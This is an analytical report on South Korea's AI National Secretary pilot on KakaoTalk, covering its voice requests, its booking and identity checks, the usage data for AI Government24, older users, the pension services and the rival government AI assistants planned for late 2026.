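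A recogniser that seems very accurate word by word could still produce a fair number of wrong bookings if nobody checked them. If the software recovered each of the three details correctly 97% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right in 0.97³, or about 91%, of requests. Roughly one request in eleven would contain a mistake. Real errors tend to cluster, though, because noise from a busy street affects the whole sentence.

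A confirmation step would catch most of these mistakes. Before sending the booking to e-Share, the chat could show the venue, address, day, date, time and any fee, and wait for the user's approval. A vague question such as "Shall I book it?" would be much less useful, because the user couldn't tell whether the software had misheard them.

Confirmation can't catch a mistake that ends the conversation before there is a booking to confirm. If the software searches for four o'clock instead of three and finds no free courts, it may reply only that nothing is available. The user may then give up, even though a court was free at three. The simplest remedy is to state the search terms in the reply, as in "No tennis courts are free in Gwangju at 4 p.m. on Saturday 20 June."

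The reports of the May update don't mention a confirmation step for bookings. According to *카톡에 "업무 메시지 정리해줘" 요청하니 라이언이 "11시까지 회신해야"⋯12월 시범 운영* (정, 2026), Kakao expects users of Kanana Space, a voice assistant it presented in October, to approve important actions such as sending a message or making a payment. It would be odd for a public service to complete bookings without confirmation, but the plan for Kanana Space doesn't establish how the AI National Secretary works.

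Other developers worry about the same problem. The telecoms company KT is preparing an assistant for AI for All, a free national AI service, with partners including the web portal Daum. Daum's head of search acknowledged in October that the assistant could misunderstand someone and make an unwanted booking (안, 2026, *여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥*). The group planned to examine such cases in a beta test and was still discussing with its partners what authority the user should have over the final action. Booking a public tennis court by mistake costs little compared with booking a hotel by mistake, but it can keep other people off the court until someone cancels the booking.

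### What still needs a screen

Voice doesn't replace the identity check, which users complete on the screen. The ministry still required this check in September for people to see their pension records through the service, according to ZDNet Korea.

The voice recognition function that Kakao added recognises what someone says. The term sometimes also means identifying a person by the sound of their voice, which some banks have used as a security check. Neither Kakao nor the ministry presented the function as a way to identify the speaker, and using it that way for address records would be risky now that software can imitate voices.

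Kakao's March release mentions authentication for certificates but not for facility bookings, so it is less clear whether bookings require it. Facility staff still have to know who is coming, so the user presumably has to supply or confirm some personal details.

The screen also remains the natural place to compare several courts, check an address or read a finished certificate. Lee reported that visitors who tried the service at the public-sector AI exhibition in June, a month after the voice update, still used a touchscreen. Exhibition halls are noisy, which makes touch the safer choice for a demonstration, so this doesn't mean that voice worked badly.

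It is also doubtful that the service answers aloud. In May, Kakao presented voice as a way to enter requests and did not mention spoken replies. By contrast, when Busan Metropolitan City (2026) launched its own chatbot, AI Boogi News, on 26 May, it advertised real-time voice conversations, including some in dialect, with answers in the voice of its mascot, Boogi.

Evidence from later in the year also suggests that the AI National Secretary replies in text. In October, 정 wrote that the AI in KakaoTalk had so far communicated mainly through text in the chat window. Kakao presented spoken conversation as a new feature of Kanana Space, in which users swipe the screen with two fingers, ask a question aloud and hear a reply from the cartoon character Ryan. They can switch to text where speaking is awkward. Kakao planned to begin testing it with selected users in December.

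In August, 서울신문 credited the voice function with improving access for people who struggle with digital services. This is plausible for people who read comfortably but type slowly, but less so for those who can't read the replies, because they would still need a screen reader or another person's help to choose a court or complete the identity check.

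## Evidence on who asks in ordinary language and whether voice helps them

The most detailed figures on how South Koreans phrase requests to a government AI come from AI Government24, the conversational search service that the ministry opened on the same day as the AI National Secretary. The figures test an assumption behind the voice commands, that people would rather describe what they need than look up a document's name. They can't show whether voice works, because people type their questions to AI Government24.

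### Three months of typed questions

Hwang Kyu-cheol, who heads the ministry's AI government office, presented the results on 30 June 2026. The service had recorded 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries in about three months, according to *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화* (한, 2026). Keywords, mainly the names of official services, made up 93% of the queries, and only 7% were sentences in ordinary language, such as "I've moved house".

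Another report of the briefing, 전자신문's *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝* (2026), gives the 93% as a share of users instead of queries. 한's version is probably right, because both articles describe the age-group figures as shares of questions. The discrepancy matters little because the service had almost as many users as queries.

The totals work out to 1.07 queries per counted user. If everyone in the count entered at least one query, no more than 7% of them can have entered a second. A clarifying question such as "Do you want the certificate or the extract?" requires another message from the user, so such exchanges must have been uncommon, unless the ministry counted a whole conversation as one query. Most people seem to have used AI Government24 as a search box, typing a name and then either following a link or giving up.

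The user total is also hard to interpret because the reports don't explain how the ministry counted users. If it counted each person once, the total equalled more than half the number of people on the resident register, which is conceivable for the government's main website. But "cumulative" may mean that the ministry added up daily visitors, in which case someone who visited on five days counts as five users.

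Seven per cent of the total is about 2.1 million sentences, or some 23,000 a day. The share was higher among users in their teens or younger (10.8%) and those aged 60 and over (8.7%). The ministry said this was because these groups are less familiar with administrative terms or prefer to explain their situation. That is plausible, but the share among older users was only 1.7 percentage points above the average, and more than nine in ten of their queries were keywords. Relatives may also have typed some of the older users' queries for them.

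In one of the ministry's examples, a user wrote that they were 70, lived alone and wanted to know what benefits the government offered, misspelling the word for "benefits". The AI recommended a care service for older people and a job scheme, then guided the user to an application. A conventional keyword search would have been of little use because the user did not know the name of either programme.

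Requests for certificates are different because many people already know the certificate's name. The everyday word for a resident registration certificate, *deungbon*, takes six keystrokes on a standard Korean keyboard. A voice command saves very little effort, except for someone who finds any typing difficult.

However, people who type in keywords may still speak in sentences. They are used to typing a noun into a search engine, but few people talk to each other that way. The 7% could therefore underestimate how many users of a voice service would describe their needs in full. The ministry could find out by comparing spoken and typed requests to the AI National Secretary, which accepts both.

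### Applications and abandoned requests

The ministry also reported that 54.9% of the AI's recommendations led to the application stage. That is respectable for a search tool, but people who reach an application still have to prove their identity and finish it. The reports give no equivalent figure for the older Government24 search, so it isn't clear how much the AI improved on it.

Another 18.7% of users left while waiting for a reply. If that rate applied to the cumulative total, about 5.3 million visits would have been abandoned. The two percentages have different bases, so adding them and treating the remainder as people the AI had failed would be wrong.

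People with a definite aim, such as getting a seal certificate or a land record, often gave up when a reply took six seconds or more, while people looking for benefits they might qualify for were willing to wait longer. Six seconds is a rough guide, because the ministry observed ordinary use and did not vary the delay in an experiment. Slow replies may have coincided with busy periods or difficult questions, which could themselves have put people off.

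The finding matters for voice because most people who ask the AI National Secretary for a certificate also have a definite aim. With speech, the software has to detect that the user has finished, and usually has to transcribe the request, before the language model can begin. Speaking may still be quicker overall than typing, particularly for slow typists. But users will notice any silence after the request, and if they are unsure whether the phone picked up their speech, they have more reason to give up than users who can see their typed message in the chat.

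The ministry planned to improve voice conversation in AI Government24 and add special screens and sample questions for older people. The June results can't be used to predict how well these changes will work, because they cover only people who had already reached the service and managed to type something, and leave out the people voice is supposed to help most.

### Where older people get stuck

About 96% of South Koreans aged 60 and over use a smartphone, according to a July 2026 Gallup Korea survey cited in 김 (2026), *60대 이상 96%가 스마트폰 쓰지만...기차표 예약도 키오스크도 "얘야, 대신 해다오"*. The headline also indicates that many still ask a younger relative to book train tickets or operate a kiosk. To be much use to them, voice would have to address the difficulty of using the phone, since most already have one.

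The ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body that promotes digital technology, surveyed 4,000 people about online government services in August and September 2024. 행정안전부·한국지능정보사회진흥원's *2024년 전자정부서비스 이용실태조사 요약보고서* sets out the results by age:

| Finding in 2024 | All aged 16–74 | Aged 60–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Used an online government service | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| Used one on a mobile device | 81.9% | 66.7% |
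| Knew of government services that use AI | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| Used a government service with AI | 16.4% | 5.0% |
| Could easily find the right website or app (people who had looked for a service) | 75.9% | 44.8% |
| Found applying convenient (people who had applied) | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging voice. Older people had more trouble than the population as a whole finding the right website or app, by 31 points, but those who had applied were almost as likely to call the process convenient. This comparison makes the application process look easier than it is, because it leaves out people who got lost before reaching it. Even so, it suggests that an assistant could help a lot just by letting people describe what they want in plain language and taking them to the right place, and typing the request would work as well as speaking it.

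The survey also gives some support for putting the assistant inside KakaoTalk. Among people who used online government services, 21.5% did so through social media or messengers, up 8.3 percentage points from a year earlier. But even in a familiar app, people have to know that the AI National Secretary exists before they can use it.

Identity checks are a harder problem to solve. Among people who had not used online government services, 42.8% gave complicated authentication and procedures as a reason, and 49.7% thought visiting or phoning would be easier. Non-users made up 8% of the population, or about 320 people in a sample of this size, so these percentages are reasonably informative.

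In the same survey, 68.7% of people aged 60 to 74 who found mobile government services inconvenient complained about logging in or authentication. But only 0.3% of all mobile users found the services inconvenient, which would be about ten people in the whole sample, so the 68.7% figure is weak evidence of what older people need.

The survey included nobody aged 75 or over, the group most likely to have trouble with small keys and unfamiliar screens, so it probably understates the difficulties of old age. The interviews also ended about 18 months before the AI National Secretary opened, so the 5% who had used a government service with AI had used something else, often a simple chatbot.

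### What the digital-divide figures measure

The Ministry of Science and ICT publishes a broader measure of the digital divide each year. DigitalToday reported that in the 2025 survey, groups the ministry considers digitally vulnerable reached 77.9% of the general public's level. Asia Business Daily's *Four Out of Ten Adolescents Are Overdependent on Smartphones* reports that older people scored lowest, at 71.8%, followed by farmers and fishers at 80.6%, people with disabilities at 84.1% and people on low incomes at 97%.

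These are index scores with the general public set at 100. They do not mean that 71.8% of older people can use digital services. The overall score has three components: 96.6 for access to devices and the internet, 65.9 for skills and 80.5 for use. The figures fit a formula that gives access a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each:

0.2 × 96.6 + 0.4 × 65.9 + 0.4 × 80.5 = 77.9.

Skills are the weakest component. A good voice service might let people do more with the skills they have, which could raise the score for use without changing the score for skills. Voice can do little for access, where the gap is already small.

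The average score of 84.1% for people with disabilities combines groups that voice would affect very differently. Someone who can't easily use their hands may benefit a great deal from speaking a request. A blind person may prefer to speak requests but still need a screen reader for the rest. The keyboard will probably remain better for a deaf person or someone whose speech others find hard to understand. The average doesn't show how many people are in each group.

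Some adults who are neither old nor disabled also have difficulty with devices. The Ministry of Education surveyed 10,000 adults and announced in August 2025 that one in four struggled to use digital devices or technologies in everyday life. About 8.2% of adults, or 3.5 million people, had trouble with basic operations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Digital Literacy Gap Widens by Region, Education, and Income*. Many people could potentially use voice commands, but those who can't perform basic operations on a phone may also have trouble opening the chat and finding the microphone.

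### How many older people use AI

Estimates of how many older people have used AI vary widely:

| Population | What people had used | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Older people nationally, 2025 | AI services | 30.2% |
| People in their 60s nationally, 2025 | Generative AI | 14.3% |
| People aged 70 and over nationally, 2025 | Generative AI | 4.9% |
| Seoul residents aged 60 and over, 2025 | AI services | 68% |

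The national figures come from 뉴스토마토's *생성형 AI 경험률 60대 14% 그쳐…KT, 은퇴자 활용 AI 교육 확대* (2026), which combines two government surveys. The Seoul figure comes from Asia Business Daily's *86% of Seoul Residents Have Used AI Services*.

Seoul residents may well use more AI than people elsewhere, but that can't explain everything. The city's survey found that 86% of residents of all ages had used AI services, while a separate survey of 5,500 residents found that only about four in ten had used generative AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *4 Out of 10 Seoul Residents Use Generative AI*. "AI services" evidently covers much more. Generative AI is the closer comparison for the AI National Secretary, because people use the service by putting requests to a language model. Very few people over 70 had used generative AI before the service opened.

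Only about a quarter of people in their 60s who had not used generative AI said that they didn't know how, and the proportion was almost the same among those aged 70 and over. Voice might help some of them, but the rest gave other reasons. They may have seen no need for generative AI, in which case an easier way to use it would not change much.

A more detailed study also suggests that better technology alone may not bring in the people who have the most difficulty. In *노인의 디지털 정보화 수준이 인공지능 서비스 활용도에 미치는 영향*, 김효주, 홍석호 and 장은하 (2026) analysed 2023 data on 1,239 internet users aged 65 and over. They used a statistical method that groups similar people, and identified those who solved digital problems themselves, those who made heavy use of helpers, and a digitally excluded group. The excluded group was older, less educated and included more women than the other two.

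Among the people who solved problems themselves, those with stronger digital skills used more AI services. In the excluded group, the researchers found no significant link between AI use and any of their measures of digital ability. Skills could still matter in that group, since a link would be hard to detect if hardly anyone in it used AI. The study also measured people at only one point in time, and it missed the most excluded people because it included only internet users. The researchers recommend support tailored to each of the three groups and policies that encourage older people to use digital helpers.

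In November 2026, a Financial News reporter interviewed older men around Tapgol Park in central Seoul, a popular meeting place for retired people. One man in his 80s could make calls and read text messages but had trouble installing apps and signing up for services. When several notices appeared on the screen, he didn't know which to press. A man in his 70s had heard of AI on the news but was unsure what people did with it, and asked whether a machine would really make a phone call for him.

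The interviews are anecdotal, and the men were discussing AI assistants and restaurant kiosks in general, not the AI National Secretary. Still, the man in his 80s is a good test of the claim about voice. If he already has KakaoTalk, he could say "issue my certificate" without installing anything or typing. But he would then have to pick an authentication provider, enter his details and approve a request, which is close to the sequence of screens he finds confusing. If he had never signed up with a provider, he would have to do that first.

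Voice looks more promising for people who use KakaoTalk comfortably and have authenticated before, but dislike typing because of poor eyesight, stiff fingers or unfamiliarity with the keyboard. There may be a great many of them, but the surveys can't show how many because they report age and general skill without separating slow typing from other difficulties.

### Song's case for voice

Jinsoon Song, a public administration scholar at Dong-A University, makes the broadest Korean argument for voice in public services in *The Introducing voice-based public services for strengthening the accessibility* (2022). Song regards access to government information as a basic right. If a service depends on reading and typing, people who do neither well risk losing that right in practice. Letting them speak to the service would then be a matter of fairness as well as convenience.

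Song interviewed five specialists by email between August and December 2020: two from the software industry, a local-government official who worked on AI policy, a researcher, and a contributor to an AI magazine. They expected voice to be faster because users would not have to write or click through menus. They also thought it would help people who can't write, people with disabilities, older people, farmers and fishers, and families with members from abroad. Several added that voice assistants would free officials to deal with harder cases.

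These are sensible predictions from people who know the technology, though some of them build it for a living. Song did not interview anyone as a representative of the groups voice was supposed to help, or observe people from those groups using a voice service.

The study also includes an online survey of 112 people. On most questions, more respondents were positive than negative. For example, 38.3% agreed and 18.1% strongly agreed that AI speakers in government agencies would be more convenient for society. These attitudes are encouraging, but the sample included 29 people in their 60s and apparently nobody older, and everyone in it could already complete an online questionnaire. The questions were also about speakers in government agencies, so respondents may have pictured something quite different from a voice command in a messenger.

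Song describes the survey as small and preliminary and uses it to gauge whether citizens would be receptive to the idea. It suggests that the public was not hostile. To show that voice makes services easier, researchers would have to give people a task, such as getting a certificate, and record who finished it.

Song also mentions two earlier Korean projects that resemble the AI National Secretary. In 2021 the government offered the original National Secretary's consultation service on KT's GiGA Genie smart speaker. The island province of Jeju planned to let people request about 30 common documents by voice. The Jeju plan is closer in purpose because it was to start with people who had difficulty obtaining these documents. A launch on KakaoTalk reaches far more people but is likely to attract confident users first.

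Song's study goes further on identity checks than Kakao and the ministry have, proposing to combine a PIN or cryptographic method with the individual characteristics of a person's voice. This would remove some of the on-screen steps that make authentication difficult, but it would bring back the risk of someone imitating the voice.

### Dialects, older voices and impaired speech

People who prefer to speak will benefit from voice commands only if the software recognises what they say. Speech recognisers are trained on recordings and usually perform worse on kinds of speech that were rare in them. Older people may speak more slowly, pause mid-phrase or have a weaker voice. Illness can affect articulation, and some conditions, such as a stroke, can make both speaking and typing difficult. Voice loses its main advantage for people with these conditions if the recogniser works poorly.

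Song considered the risk that a recogniser might not understand regional dialects, but one of the interviewed specialists thought this would matter little for government services because people would use standard Korean. Song adds that about 70% of dialect speakers can accurately recognise the standard language. That figure measures whether people understand standard Korean, not whether a voice service would understand them. It also offers little reassurance, since it implies that about 30% have some difficulty with the standard language.

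The specialist's argument has some merit, because the name of a certificate is the same in every region. A dialect speaker's request will normally contain the standard term even if the rest of the sentence is regional. Pronunciation can still cause trouble. In the south-east, many older speakers don't distinguish the vowel in the first syllable of *deungbon* from a neighbouring one. A recogniser should handle this, because the alternative pronunciation doesn't match the name of another common document. Place names and times are harder to recognise, since several interpretations may make sense.

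Korean researchers often use the character error rate, a version of word error rate that counts written syllables instead of words and is less sensitive to differences in spacing. A request such as "Book a tennis court in Gwangju at three on the 20th" has about 16 syllables in Korean, so at an error rate of 6%, requests of that length would average about one wrong syllable each.

An average error rate across all speakers could also hide a high rate among older people, so it would not be enough to support a claim about them. In a hypothetical test where younger users made 90% of the recordings, error rates of 3% for younger users and 15% for older users would give an overall rate of 4.2%. Kakao announced the voice feature without giving an error rate for older speakers, dialect speakers or people with speech impairments.

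Busan's dialect-speaking chatbot, AI Boogi News, offers only limited evidence. Busan Metropolitan City tested it with residents before the launch and said that most participants rated the voice conversations and the animated mascot positively. The city did not say how many people took part, how old they were or how often the chatbot understood them.

The city also had different aims. It expected the dialect feature to feel familiar to residents and entertain visitors, and its chatbot provides information about city news and policies rather than certificates. People may enjoy hearing a mascot speak in the local accent even if the service is no more accurate. A misunderstanding also matters less when someone asks about weekend events, because they can ask again.

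### Usage of the AI National Secretary itself

As of early December 2026, neither the ministry nor Kakao appears to have published usage, completion or satisfaction figures for the AI National Secretary. There is no public count of how many people have used voice, received the document they wanted or given up at the identity check. This is surprising given how much the ministry disclosed about AI Government24 after about three months.

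서울신문 wrote in August that the service had handled some 100 types of certificate and 1,200 types of facility booking. Those figures describe the range on offer, not the number of certificates issued or bookings made. The newspaper also reported praise from users who needed loan documents, which is a good sign, but its summary doesn't include the number of users and links their praise to the service in general rather than to voice.

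The total number of users would not show whether voice helps people either, because voice helps with only some of the steps in getting a certificate. Suppose 100 people open the service, 80 of them can make a typed request, and 60% of those who make a request pass the identity check. Then 48 people get their certificate. If voice raises the number who can make a request to 95 and everything else stays the same, 57 people get one. In this invented example, voice helps nine more people get a certificate, while the identity check stops 38 people who made a request.

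Kakao could measure voice use and completion rates without a new survey, because its software presumably records whether a request began as speech or text and whether the user went on to authenticate and receive a document. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, however, because people who choose to speak may have more trouble with phones to begin with, and a lower completion rate among them could hide a real benefit. A fairer test would give similar people the same task, assign some to a version with the microphone and others to one without it, and report the results separately for older people and for people with different disabilities.

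## Pensions, more services and competing assistants, June to December 2026

In September 2026 the AI National Secretary added pension services to the certificates and facility bookings it already offered. By then the government was also preparing other assistants, some of which would issue the same certificates.

### How a private app offers a public service

Digital Service Opening is the ministry's programme for letting private apps offer public services. Normally a public body runs both the system that holds its records and the website people use to reach it. Under the programme, it keeps the record system and provides an API, and a bank or messaging company builds screens or a chat for making the requests the API accepts. When someone uses the service, the app collects their details, has them authenticate if necessary, sends the request and displays the answer.

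None of this requires AI. A bank can offer a public service through an ordinary button, and Naver was selling SRT train tickets through the programme before the pilot opened. An AI agent can use the same kind of connection.

The ministry had opened 46 services since 2023 when it announced 21 more on 10 June 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Health Insurance Card Issuance and Workers' Compensation Claims Now Available* (2026). The article names six of them:

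| Service | Public body |
|---|---|
| Issuing and checking a mobile health insurance card | National Health Insurance Service |
| "All My Medications at a Glance" | Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service |
| Claiming back treatment costs after a work injury | Korea Workers' Compensation and Welfare Service |
| Booking traditional music performances | National Gugak Center |
| Booking hikes and treks | Korea Forest Service |
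| Checking a person's status as a "national meritorious person" | Korea Veterans Welfare and Healthcare Corporation |

The headline's "now available" was premature. The ministry had chosen the services, but it still had to invite companies to apply, select them and work with them on the connections. A company that takes part may also offer a service through a menu instead of an AI agent. The 21 services are therefore candidates for the AI National Secretary and don't belong in its total.

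The ministry also planned standard APIs and shared infrastructure for AI services, so that developers would not have to adapt an agent to each public body's data formats, such as six-digit or eight-digit dates of birth. Hwang Kyu-cheol, the ministry's AI government chief, called the programme "the core foundation for AI services". The description is fair, because Kanana cannot fulfil even a correctly interpreted request if no public body has opened the service.

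### From a pension agreement to a working service

Kakao began working on pensions before it released the voice feature. On 31 March, three weeks after the pilot opened, Kakao (2026) announced an agreement with the National Pension Service, which runs the country's public pension scheme. Kakao would use its AI to simplify access to pension services, and the two organisations would explore how AI could help with the agency's administration. They did not specify any services or dates.

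On 17 September the ministry and the pension agency opened four services to private apps. The plan that ZDNet Korea reported that day had gone as follows by early December:

| Pension service | Where | Planned start | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a contribution record | AI National Secretary on KakaoTalk | 17 September | Open |
| Voluntary enrolment | AI National Secretary on KakaoTalk | End of September | Open since 30 September |
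| Reporting that payments will resume | Woori Bank's app and others | From December | No reported opening |
| Applying for help with contributions on a low income | Woori Bank's app and others | From December | No reported opening |

The last two services are for "regional subscribers", people such as the self-employed who pay their contributions themselves rather than through an employer. The ministry had promised only to introduce the two services in stages from December, so their absence in the first days of that month isn't a delay.

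It is less clear which services the other apps will carry. ZDNet Korea's wording links only the last two to Woori Bank and its peers. 헤럴드경제's *“내 국민연금 가입내역 알려줘”* (2026) describes the December expansion as "including" those two, so the record lookup and voluntary enrolment may be added too.

KakaoTalk users can look up their pension record by asking in ordinary words and verifying their identity. The chat then shows how much they have paid and for how many months. Previously, they had to use the pension agency's website or app, or visit one of its customer centres.

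The number of months matters because people need at least ten years of contributions to receive the pension. 헤럴드경제 illustrates this with a "Ms Kim", who has stopped working. She looks up her contributions on KakaoTalk, finds that she has less than ten years and applies for voluntary enrolment, which lets people outside the compulsory scheme join by choice. The story shows how the two services fit together, but Ms Kim is presumably invented, because the newspaper published it about two weeks before enrolment opened.

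### Why enrolment is harder than issuing a certificate

A certificate reproduces information the government already holds, and someone who receives the wrong one can usually discard it and ask again. Enrolment commits a person to monthly payments, so a misunderstanding can cost them money until someone notices it.

ZDNet Korea described the process when enrolment opened on 30 September. Users can ask the service to check whether they are eligible. They can then choose a monthly income as the basis for their contributions and see an estimate of what they would pay. If they need to prove their identity, they use a Kakao certificate, the company's digital credential. Before applying, they review the estimate and other information and give final consent.

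Eligibility for voluntary enrolment is more complicated than eligibility for a copy of one's own address record, because it depends on whether the person already has to belong to the scheme, which people may not know. The rules may also change. In October the pension agency was pursuing a plan to count spouses and young people without earnings as regional subscribers while excusing them from payments, according to 인사이트's *“전업주부·무소득 청년도 연금 받는다”* (2026). The agency wanted to close a coverage gap affecting 9.54 million people. Kakao expects voluntary enrolment to be useful to full-time homemakers and students, so the plan could change the status of the people the new service is for. A language model trained on the old rules might keep producing outdated answers, which is a good reason to take the answer from the agency's system.

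The choice of income is another source of error, especially by voice. One of Kakao's examples is a question about the contribution on 3 million won a month. At the 2026 contribution rate of 9.5%, the answer is

0.095 × 3,000,000 = 285,000 won a month.

In Korean, 3 million is *sambaek-man* and 4 million is *sabaek-man*, a difference of one consonant. If the software transcribed 3 million as 4 million, the monthly contribution would be 380,000 won, which is 95,000 won too much. Users can catch this error at the review step only if the screen shows the income as well as the contribution, because someone who had never seen the correct contribution would have little reason to question 380,000 won on its own.

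People also have to decide whether enrolling is worth the money. Suppose Ms Kim had paid for seven years and needed three more to reach the minimum. At 285,000 won a month, she would pay about 10.3 million won, before any increase in the rate. To decide, she would need to know roughly what pension she would receive and whether a lower contribution would suit her better. The functions Kakao announced deal with the cost but not the expected pension, so an agent that helps people apply could make enrolment easier without helping them decide whether to enrol.

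The final consent is a real safeguard and is better documented than any in the May booking update. A Kakao representative said the pension link proved that people could handle sensitive public services safely in a KakaoTalk conversation. The launch shows that Kakao and the agency have built a procedure for this, but to show that it is safe, they would need to report how many people enrolled, how many chose the wrong income and how many later cancelled because they had misunderstood.

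### The ministry's other assistants

The ministry is building a second certificate agent on its own website. In June it announced plans to issue certificates through AI Government24, starting with popular documents such as the resident registration certificate and the land register. 한 reported that users would talk to the AI and authenticate instead of filling in an online form. The start date was December (김, 2026, *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화*).

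The same day, 김 (2026), in *[하반기 달라지는 것] AI가 정부 서비스 찾아준다…'AI 정부24' 12월 정식 개통*, wrote that AI Government24 as a whole would move from pilot to full service in December. As of 5 December, there was no report that the certificate agent had opened.

Accounts of the plan differ on voice. 전자신문 described an agent that would issue documents through spoken conversation alone. 한 mentioned only conversation with the AI, and listed better voice features separately, among the ministry's plans for older people. The first version may therefore rely on typing. The ministry was also considering letting the AI read certificates people already had, so it could give more specific answers.

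The new agent would remove much of the difference between AI Government24 and the AI National Secretary, because both would handle the entire process for the most popular certificates.

On 25 August the ministry presented the cabinet with a strategy to connect Government24, the National Secretary's notices and a service that alerts people to benefits. From 2027, people would use all three through a single, personalised "AI National Secretary", according to 박 (2026), in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*. The government also planned round-the-clock AI advice on welfare, safety, tax, agriculture, and food and medicines.

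This plan has the same name as the pilot that had been running since March. Yun, the minister, had already used the name for both when reporting to President Lee Jae-myung on 5 August. According to ZDNet Korea, Yun listed the AI National Secretary among the achievements of the first half of the year and promised an "AI National Secretary" that would tell people about benefits before they asked.

The reports don't cover what will happen to the KakaoTalk version. The ministry could make KakaoTalk one of several ways to use the new service, keep the two separate or end the pilot. The first option would fit the ministry's policy of using private apps, but "a single window" could also mean a government website.

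### AI for All

A different ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, is responsible for AI for All. It chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to offer free AI services to the public. The services will combine a general chatbot with agents that connect to government systems. They were in final reviews on 2 December and are due to launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

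The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet on 1 December that AI for All would help with taxes and government certificates. He also said its technology was almost 90% as good as some paid foreign services, according to *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A day later, The Korea Herald reported that Bae had promised quality on a par with global companies. Neither report mentions a test behind the comparison, and a general quality score would be weak evidence that a service can issue the right certificate.

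The groups outlined their plans at a briefing on 4 September, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. SK Telecom planned agents that people could reach by telephone and text message if they had difficulty with apps or websites. These agents would handle authentication, payments and applications for public services. KT's service, Ieum, would combine a general agent with public services, education, finance and shopping.

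Kakao partnered with the LG group and planned to offer its service mainly through KakaoTalk. Ko Jin-tae, an executive at LG Uplus, told 정 in September that they planned to use two of Kakao's Kanana models and two of LG's EXAONE models. In the same interview, Kim Se-ung, the Kakao vice president, said that Kakao's work with the interior ministry had been important preparation, and that public services would be its main focus in 2026. The service would begin as a basic chatbot with as many agent functions as Kakao could manage. If a task took longer, Kakao would send follow-up messages to help the user finish it.

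In October, Yoo Yongha, who had presented the May voice update, said the trial version had only some of the planned functions. 정 reported that Kakao wanted to see whether people came back after trying it once. By then Kakao was working with 34 companies and institutions. From 2027 it hoped to let users design their own agents by describing what they wanted, such as one that helps book a health check.

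Kakao wants 5 million monthly active users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Kim said Kakao had based the first target partly on the early growth of KakaoPay, its payment service, and partly on what the company felt it had to achieve. Kim thinks Korean mobile services struggle to grow if they fail to attract a million users early on.

Five million is about 10% of KakaoTalk's monthly users. With a launch on 15 December, Kakao would have 17 days to reach it and would need an average of about 294,000 new users a day, or fewer if some joined during the trial. That may be possible, because Kakao plans to put the service on KakaoTalk's main screens. But a person who opens it once normally counts as a monthly active user, so Kakao could reach the target even if the service completed few useful tasks. Return visits, which Kakao examined in the trial, would be a better measure.

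A survey commissioned by Financial News and published on 15 November provides some evidence of demand for help with public services. It asked 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 which functions of AI for All they wanted to use. The most popular was searching for information and getting answers, chosen by 68.5%, followed by guidance on government support and public services, including help with applications, chosen by 38.6%. The second option combines learning about a benefit with applying for one, and doesn't show how many people want an AI to obtain certificates. The survey also excluded people aged 60 and over, whom SK Telecom's telephone service might help most.

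### What each assistant offers someone who needs a certificate

On 5 December 2026, a person who needed a resident registration certificate could already ask the AI National Secretary for one. The alternatives were still plans:

| Assistant | Who runs it | What it offers for certificates | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI National Secretary pilot | The ministry, with Kakao and Naver | About 100 types, with voice requests on KakaoTalk | Open |
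| AI Government24 | The ministry | Directions to the right application; later, popular certificates through conversation | Directions available, issuing due from December |
| Single AI National Secretary | The ministry | Personalised services through one window; certificates not specified | Planned for 2027 |
| AI for All: SK Telecom | SK Telecom's group, for the Ministry of Science and ICT | Certificates through Government24, under consideration | Due 15 December |
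| AI for All: KT | KT's group, for the same ministry | Public services; certificates not specified | Due 15 December |
| AI for All: Kakao | Kakao's group, for the same ministry | Help with applications; certificates not specified | Due 15 December |

The new assistants may add little for someone who uses KakaoTalk comfortably, since that person would still have to authenticate and would receive the same certificate. AI Government24 may appeal more to people who would rather deal directly with the government or who don't yet know which document they need.

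SK Telecom's plan could make a larger difference because people could make a request by telephone, without finding an icon or opening a chat. But SK Telecom would need a secure way to identify callers and somewhere to send the document, because the usual authentication methods and the electronic wallet that holds the finished certificate both rely on a smartphone screen. If it texted callers a link to a website, some would still have trouble getting the document.

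KakaoTalk users may also have to choose between two assistants in the app. The AI National Secretary has an icon in the "More" tab, while Yoo's October presentation suggested that people would open AI for All from a channel in their chat list. Someone who wants a certificate is unlikely to know or care which ministry is responsible for each assistant. Kakao could spare users the choice by passing certificate requests from AI for All to the AI National Secretary, but it has not announced that it will.

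### Why the government wants several channels

The interior ministry's main argument is convenience. It wants people to use public services in apps they already have, without looking for a particular agency's website. It is applying the same policy to the older National Secretary. In November that service began sending notices through NHpay and NH Cok Bank, two apps from the agricultural co-operative group NongHyup, according to 이데일리's *놓치기 쉬운 행정정보, NHpay·콕뱅크서도 확인…분야도 확대* (2026).

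The National Secretary's early history supports this policy. In 2021, more than twice as many people subscribed through Toss as through KakaoTalk, even though KakaoTalk had more users. The ministry might have missed many of those people if it had offered the service only on the most popular app.

Bae also wants AI for All to create a market for South Korean AI companies and give people a free alternative to foreign subscriptions. President Lee presented it as a matter of national security and said, "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us." These aims explain why the science ministry is interested in general chatbots when the interior ministry already has a certificate service, but not why each group needs its own way to obtain a certificate.

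Critics quoted by Financial News warned that AI for All could become a "half" service that works only with the companies in each group. Users might then need several assistants, such as KT's for KT's partners and Kakao's for Kakao's, to do what the government has presented as the job of one. An industry source said developers lacked a common government standard for access to public data and systems, and experts called for clearer rules on liability.

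Duplication is also a concern, though some of it is harmless. Several companies can use an API once a public body has built it, and competition may lead them to make better assistants. But each company has to teach its own agent the difference between a certificate and an extract, test it with older people's voices and correct its mistakes. Different assistants may also give users different advice about the same rule.

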